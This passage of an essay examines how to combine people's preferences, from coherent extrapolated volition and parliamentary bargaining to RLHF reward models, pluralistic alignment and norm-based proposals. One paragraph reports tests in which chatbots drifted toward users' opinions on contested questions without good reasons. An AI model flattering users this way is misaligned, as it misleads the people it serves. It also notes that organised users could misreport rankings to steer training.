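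Nesov replied that people recognise some of their answers as errors, and that a definition of preference shouldn't make those errors correct. He said he wasn't proposing a method. He is right about the petrol drinker, but his point doesn't show that every person has exactly one error-free ranking. A friend can also help without such a ranking. Arbital suggests offering the person all three toppings at once, finding out which she enjoys most, or explaining that her preferences form a circle and asking what she wants done about it.

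Even if everyone has correct answers in Nesov's sense, a believer could be right about wanting compulsory rest while Chloe is equally right about wanting to work.

### Whose wishes count

Arbital proposes extrapolating the wishes of all living humans. It leaves out other mammals because people will protect animals anyway if reflection shows that they should, and because an animal's extrapolated wishes might be horrible. It acknowledges that both reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the wishes of the people who build the system. The remaining reason for including all living humans is political, because they may fight over a system that ignores them, which animals and the dead can't do.

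Small children and isolated tribes can't fight over it either. The page includes them because ignoring powerless people seems unkind, because they will live in the future that the system shapes, and because their relatives might object. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary to agree on. But a critic commenting on the page listed other groups people could argue for, including everyone who has ever lived and all creatures whose wishes the system could plausibly extrapolate. He added that equal weights might not prevent a fight, because they would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators.

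*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* sets out further possibilities, such as extrapolating the wishes of one person, a subset of humanity, or each person separately. Yudkowsky opposes starting with separate extrapolations because people could later move from a collective decision to individual ones, but not the other way round. He also worries that extrapolating a six-month-old's wishes alone might turn her into something her parents wouldn't recognise, because nothing in her mind specifies that she should grow into an ordinary adult.

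The procedure can't settle who counts, because the designers must first choose whose wishes to extrapolate. If they asked the extrapolated versions of the 60 believers whom to include, the answer might be "only believers", while starting with all 100 people might produce the answer "everyone". Each group would be approving its own membership, so its answer wouldn't show that the designers had started with the right people. Yudkowsky accepts that even a process that starts with everyone could end with 80 per cent of humanity voting to exclude the other 20 per cent.

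To argue for starting with everyone, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a terrible mistake. He can't expect them to extrapolate only the wishes of atheists like him, and they can't expect him to extrapolate only the wishes of Muslims. Both sides could follow the advice to include everyone. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it.

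But the electron has a mass for the scientists to find, whereas the programmers may be agreeing only because each side expects the extrapolation to support its own view. Yudkowsky supposes that the terrorists in his example would want to extrapolate far enough for everyone to recognize the truth of Islam. If they came to suspect that the extrapolation would end in atheism, they would have a reason to withdraw, as would the sixty believers.

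### Adding people up as they are

Stuart Armstrong's procedure constructs a utility function for one person. He has also considered three ways of combining such functions without extrapolating anyone's wishes. The simplest weights each person's preferences by intensity and adds them up, as in Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose each believer gets 5 from keeping the holy day and 6 from knowing that everyone else keeps it, and each of the others gets 5 from being free to work.

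| | Each of 60 believers | Each of 40 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory rest | 11 | 0 | 660 |
| Free choice | 5 | 5 | 500 |

Compulsory rest wins. Armstrong worries that simple addition may give a majority too much power in cases like this one, where many people have preferences about how others live.

He therefore considers removing all preferences about other people. Each believer then gets 5 from either option, so the total for compulsory rest falls to 300 and free choice wins with 500. But this also removes most preferences about society. If the forty also want believers' children to be free to leave the religion, that wish no longer counts, and neither does anyone's wish for strangers to have basic human rights.

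Armstrong's other option is to remove only *anti-altruistic* preferences, such as a wish that others should suffer. If all sixty believers sincerely want to save their neighbours from God's anger, compulsory rest still wins. If thirty of them mainly want to make unbelievers miserable, the total for compulsory rest drops by 180, to 480, and free choice wins. The result depends on the believers' motives, which they may not know themselves. Armstrong notes that it is hard to separate wanting higher status from wanting others to have lower status. He would still count a wish for punishment that deters people or gives a victim retribution, but not a wish for punishment as abstract justice. A believer who thinks that Sabbath-breakers simply deserve to suffer would therefore have that wish ignored, and he would call this a judgement against his religion.

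Armstrong thinks people might still agree to this option if they negotiated, because they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

### A parliament of everyone

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes how one person can conduct such a negotiation in their head. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote.

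In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, pasta with clams and lentil curry. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that vertebrates matter too, 10 per cent that all animals do, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. The largest group of delegates wants the pie, and half find the pasta acceptable. But nobody objects strongly to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

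The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins, so a very unpopular option can't win by luck.

Newberry and Ord don't apply this to disagreements between people, but we can easily do so by giving each of the 100 people one delegate. Without a deal, the lottery gives compulsory rest a 60 per cent chance. The lottery is therefore worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.6 to each believer and 0.4 × 5 = 2 to each of the others. Suppose somebody proposes closing the shops on the holy day but letting people work at home, which is worth 9 to each believer and 2.5 to each of the others. Everyone prefers this to the lottery, so all 100 delegates could vote for it. Adding up the values to each person would still favour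 compulsory rest, by 660 to 640.

The parliament also doesn't need a common scale. Doubling the numbers assigned to the forty's preferences would make free choice beat compulsory rest in Armstrong's sum, by 700 to 660. It wouldn't affect the deal, because the forty would still prefer the deal to the lottery, by 5 to 4 instead of 2.5 to 2. But many other deals would also beat the lottery for everyone, and which one the delegates reach depends on the rules of bargaining.

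The believers' delegates make concessions only because they think they might lose the lottery. If they knew the option with the most votes would win, they could use their sixty votes to impose compulsory rest. Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary delegates don't know this, but they admit that members of a real parliament would find out. An AI could keep its simulated delegates ignorant, but the sixty believers might ask why their delegates had made concessions in a vote they were certain to win.

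Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that if the parliament takes up one question at a time, it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as can happen with majority votes. If it considered every question at once, the delegates could trade a concession on holy days for one on schools, but the negotiation would be too complex to work out in practice.

The lottery also gives power to people who want to do harm. Suppose 1 per cent of humanity sincerely wants to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a lottery decides, the expected value for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Getting nothing would be better, so they would agree to let the 1 per cent use all the world's resources in exchange for not being tortured. Thomas Cederborg raised this problem, and in a 2023 note on the Arbital page Yudkowsky agreed that it rules out such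 a lottery as the starting point for bargaining. The page had relied on Bostrom's parliament to argue that a small minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them. Kira can keep a sadistic theory out of her parliament by giving it no credence, but a parliament of everyone has to include the sadists or decide that their wishes don't count.

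## Training AI systems on the pooled judgements of many people

AI developers already combine people's preferences when they train chatbots on human feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, many people, called annotators, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers usually use all the annotators' choices to train a single *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

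### Fitting one reward model to many people

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The developers choose the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

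The formula assumes that all annotators share one ranking and sometimes depart from it by chance. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer a to answer b. The fitted model scores answer a about 0.85 higher than answer b and treats the other 30 choices as noise. But the data would be the same if those 30 annotators sincerely preferred b and would pick it every time. Treating their choices as noise is therefore a normative assumption.

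The assumption is sometimes harmless. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average utility. That condition is plausible when annotators want the same things and occasionally misread an answer, but not when they want different things.

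### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose the 60 believers and 40 others who disagreed about the holy day now rate a chatbot's answers about whether shops should open that day. Answer A says shops should close, answer B presents both views, and answer C says shops should open. The believers rank the answers A, B, C, and the others rank them B, C, A.

If all pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The chatbot therefore learns to give answer B, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

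| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong percentages for every comparison and the wrong winner for the first. But each answer's two percentages add up to the same total in both columns. A's total is 120. B's is 140, because 40 per cent of people prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. C's is 40.

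These totals are the answers' Borda scores, with two points for each first place and one for each second place. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model that pools comparisons over hidden context always ranks options by Borda score, provided there are unlimited comparisons, all pairs are equally common and the model can give each option any score.

At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. If the model predicted fewer wins for B than B actually had, raising B's score would make the data more probable, so the scores couldn't be the best fit. An option's predicted number of wins against a given set of rivals rises with its score, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score.

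Training the chatbot can turn a small lead into a large one. In the standard method, the developers reward high scores but penalise the chatbot for drifting away from how it answered before. According to Halpern and colleagues, training would ideally multiply the probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)) and then rescale the probabilities, where r(y) is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favours high scores. With β = 5, a chatbot that was equally likely to give A and B would end up giving B about 4.6 times as often.

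Answer B may not be a bad choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others hate. Critics usually object that the Borda count also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Small technical decisions can change which answer ranks first. Some developers reduce the annotators' choices for each pair to a single majority verdict, which they may think only cleans up the data. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A beats both B and C, so it now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind.

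The highest-scoring answer also depends on the mix of answers being compared. Suppose a chatbot gives answer A five times, B four times and C once, and the developers compare randomly chosen pairs, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A's average win rate is 0.55 and B's is 0.50. If the chatbot adds two paraphrases of C, the rates become 0.56 and 0.58, and B overtakes A. B gains most because everyone prefers it to C.

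Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed that reward models should be robust to near-duplicate answers, so that adding one barely changes the scores of unrelated answers. Developers could give less weight to answers with many paraphrases, but they would have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one. This is harder for long answers than for candidates in an election.

People can gain by misreporting their rankings here, as they can in elections that use the Borda count. If the 60 believers pretended to rank C above B, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, and the believers would get the answer they wanted. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but an organised group of users who know that their feedback trains a chatbot might.

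*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions. Arrow's theorem implies that no such rule will have all the properties people might want. Some researchers avoid scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues include in their survey, the chatbot learns a way of answering that no other way would beat in more than half of all comparisons. With the holy day answers, it would choose A. With the vaccine, the power station and the telescope, where the majority preferences form a cycle, it would choose each a third of the time.

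These results apply less exactly to real chatbots than to elections. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig (2024), who point out that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The reward model also has to predict judgements involving new answers, questions and users, so it may fail to follow even the Borda count.

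### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from poorer families. A reward model trained on their comparisons of its answers would lead the chatbot to mention the grants less often, and some students might not learn how they could afford college.

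Suppose including the information lowers the utility of each of 80 wealthy students by 1 unit and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by 20. The net gain would be 320, but 80 per cent of students would vote against including it. If it instead lowered each wealthy student's utility by 20 and raised each poorer student's by only 1, the net loss would be 1,580, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

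Asking people to rate how much they like each answer would provide more information, but it would bring back the problem of finding a common scale.

### How far people disagree

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report the largest of the studies described here in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked them about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose the subjects themselves, though some conversations had to be about their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

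In the survey, most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The models' ranking depended on whom the researchers asked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

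Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everyone. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the American sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size did, but worse for its non-white members.

In the American sample, no model had more than a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite of the four shown. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but the 45 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Chance alone would give 25 per cent, and people with identical values might still split their votes among four similar answers. The participants were also English-speaking online workers who discussed different topics, and the models date from 2023.

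Individual participants weren't always consistent either. What they said in the survey was important to them correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. This might be because the conversations raised different issues, but we would also expect it if people construct some of their preferences when asked.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers from a fixed set. An uncensored model had written the answers to questions related to gender. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters differed in 85 per cent of cases. That includes cases where one person agreed and another strongly agreed, so the figure overstates how often people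 held opposing views.

Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. But people within each group disagreed too. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group the researchers compared.

Ali and colleagues then combined the ratings in several ways and used them to train seven language models. The table shows how much each method changed the toxicity of the models' answers.

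| How the researchers treated the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept them all | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging worked about as well, even though, like majority voting, it replaces several opinions with one number. Keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data, which may partly explain the poor result in the last row. Another language model judged the toxicity, and a less toxic chatbot doesn't necessarily represent people better. The experiment is good evidence that the method of combining ratings matters, but weaker evidence that preserving disagreement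 caused the improvement.

People may also find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 questions, with three people judging each question. For 79 per cent of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For example, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

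Chua and colleagues found that 79 per cent of questions had two or more answers with majority support, which shows that picking a single winner leaves out answers people would accept. They argue that these answers are valid from different cultural points of view, but the 79 per cent isn't evidence that culture explains it. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of questions would have had two or more with majority support.

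### Remedies that still combine preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that someone prefers a to b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. A large spread warns the developers that something they haven't recorded is affecting people's judgements.

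The researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't record which instruction each annotator had followed. The test used pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of the pairs. A model that learned a distribution of possible scores for each answer, and used a score near the bottom of that distribution, did so in 13 per cent. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness, at 66 per cent compared with 68 per cent.

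The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. Without that step, the same model preferred harmful answers 32 per cent of the time. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but it gives a lot of power to whoever objects most. Suppose one answer is worth 3 to each of 95 people and −10 to each of the other 5, while a bland answer is worth 1 to everybody. The first has the higher average, 2.35, but a rule based on the worst 1 per cent of reactions picks the bland one. Developers can see from the distribution that people disagree, but they still have to choose what to do about it.

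Another remedy is to train a separate model for each group or person. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently, though only by 3 to 5 percentage points. A believer could have a chatbot that recommends closing the shops, and his neighbour one that recommends opening them, but the town would still have to make a single decision. People within a group also disagree with each other nearly as much as people in the whole sample do, and a model for one person has far less data to learn from.

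Personal models may also end up flattering their users. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system's answers can together represent all of society's views even if it agrees with each user. A chatbot that tells every believer to rest and everybody else to work would match the town's opinions perfectly, but nobody would hear the other side from it. The chatbot could also shape the preferences it is supposed to learn.

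Developers could instead protect whichever group the model serves worst, as in MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose each person's first choice among the holy day answers gets two points and their second choice gets one. A then scores 2 with each believer and 0 with everyone else, B scores 1 and 2, and C scores 0 and 1. B's lowest score is 1, while A's and C's are 0, so the method picks B.

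This method would help the poorer students who need to know about grants, if the developers had counted them as a group. But a group that is hard to please can control the result. If one answer is worth 0.9 to most people and 0.1 to a small group, and another is worth 0.3 to most people and 0.2 to the small group, the method picks the second. It also requires comparing different people's levels of satisfaction, as Rawls's principle does.

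### Showing the disagreement

Researchers on *pluralistic alignment*, the study of how AI systems should deal with people's differing values, distinguish three approaches that don't require a chatbot to always pick a side. Under *Overton pluralism*, the chatbot presents the range of reasonable answers. Under *steerable pluralism*, it can take a particular point of view on request. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives different answers in the same proportions as the population would.

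Vishwarupe and colleagues think none of these is enough unless disagreement also stays visible within a conversation. They want a chatbot to admit the limits of its view, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and revise its answers in response to arguments rather than the user's displeasure. In small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions, and when they revised their answers, they seldom did so for good reasons. Training on human approval makes this hard to fix, because annotators often prefer answers that agree with them.

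Showing disagreement works well for the question about shops, because the user can read both views and decide. It works less well when a system has to act. An assistant booking an appointment, for example, has to pick one day. Developers would also have to decide which views are reasonable enough to show. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own test, which relies on someone's judgement of what counts as a principled change of mind.

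### Agreeing on norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to aim at preferences at all. They object that current training treats people's values as if they could simply be added up, and confuses applying a standard with expressing a personal preference. An annotator who has to pick the less harmful answer is applying a standard, and may personally prefer the other answer. A believer could, for example, judge that a public information service should present both views, while wishing that everyone would close their shops.

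They propose that the people affected by a system should agree on norms for it. The proposal draws on *contractualism*, the view that rules are justified if the people who must live under them could reasonably accept them. Different systems could have different norms, so a chatbot at a religious school might recommend rest while a chatbot for the whole town presented both sides. The 100 people might be able to agree on this arrangement even if they still disagreed about the holy day.

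Seeking rules that everyone affected could reasonably accept seems the most promising remedy for lasting disagreements, because people often accept fair rules for dealing with opponents whose goals they reject. But somebody has to decide who is affected and what happens if those people can't agree. People with more power can also hold out for better terms. If the developers imagine what everyone could reasonably accept instead of asking them, the result depends on the developers' idea of what is reasonable.

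Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also object that if the parties to an agreement have harmful values, they may simply agree to approve those values. For instance, a community where most people expect officials to take bribes might adopt a norm that lets its chatbots help arrange bribes.

### Following aspirations

Kazeev and Phan argue that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their aggregated preferences. People say they want accurate and honest systems, but in the moment they often reward answers that flatter them or confirm what they believe. Adding up those reactions would produce a chatbot that people wouldn't want on reflection.

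They also argue that many sincere and widely shared preferences harm societies. They cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and a survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. The second figure is weak evidence about preferences, because someone can believe bribery works and wish it didn't.

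Their alternative is a "floor" that no preference can override. An AI system should aim to be competent, which they measure by results instead of approval, and should stay within accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. For example, it wouldn't help with a bribe, even where bribery is common. Above the floor, it should adapt to local language and customs and respect different choices on matters such as growth versus conservation, where neither side is simply right.

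Critics may say that the floor is just another set of cultural values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it has a standard outside people's preferences. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts, and a system is honest if it says what it itself represents as true. This is convincing for accuracy and fairly convincing for honesty, but less so for competence. A plan can be good for someone's income and bad for their family, so we can't judge its results without knowing which matters more. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal decides this, but then the standard for competence depends on preferences.

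The floor may also exclude less than they want. They note that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A chatbot could give a parent there advice on doing so that was accurate, honest and lawful. To refuse on grounds of competence, it would have to put the child's health and development above the obedience the parent wants. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about whose interests count, and it doesn't follow from any of the four standards.

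### Which remedies assume a true preference

The theorem about hidden context applies to one person as well as to a crowd. Siththaranjan and colleagues count factors such as the day of the week as hidden context that can affect someone's choices. Suppose Ana declines cake in the morning but chooses it in the evening. If her assistant offers her the choice on seven mornings and three evenings, a reward model fitted to her answers scores "no cake" about 0.85 higher than cake. If it asks on three mornings and seven evenings, the model scores cake higher by the same amount.

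Training a separate model for each person therefore relies most heavily on the assumption that each person has one true preference. If that is false, the result depends on when the person is asked. The model also scores every option, so it ranks any options that Ana can't rank because her values are incommensurable. Protecting the worst-off group assumes that each group has one true preference and that the groups' scores are comparable.

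Learning a distribution of rewards requires fewer assumptions. The distribution for cake could include both Ana's low value in the morning and her high value in the evening, without treating either as a mistake. The method still assumes that Ana has a definite utility for cake in each situation, and someone still has to decide how to turn the distribution into a choice.

Neither showing disagreement nor agreeing on norms requires a true preference. An assistant could tell Ana that her morning and evening choices conflict, or the two could agree on a rule, such as a half-hour wait before it orders cake. Ana would have to agree to the rule at a particular time, and she might want to cancel it in the evening. But they could still find a workable arrangement without settling what she really wants.

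Kazeev and Phan's floor doesn't require a true preference either, but they come close to assuming one when they appeal to people's aspirations. They give more authority to what people want on reflection than to what they reward in the moment, just as Ana's doctor would put her resolution above her craving. The floor itself doesn't favour her resolution or her craving, because an assistant can be accurate, honest and law-abiding whether or not it brings her the cake.
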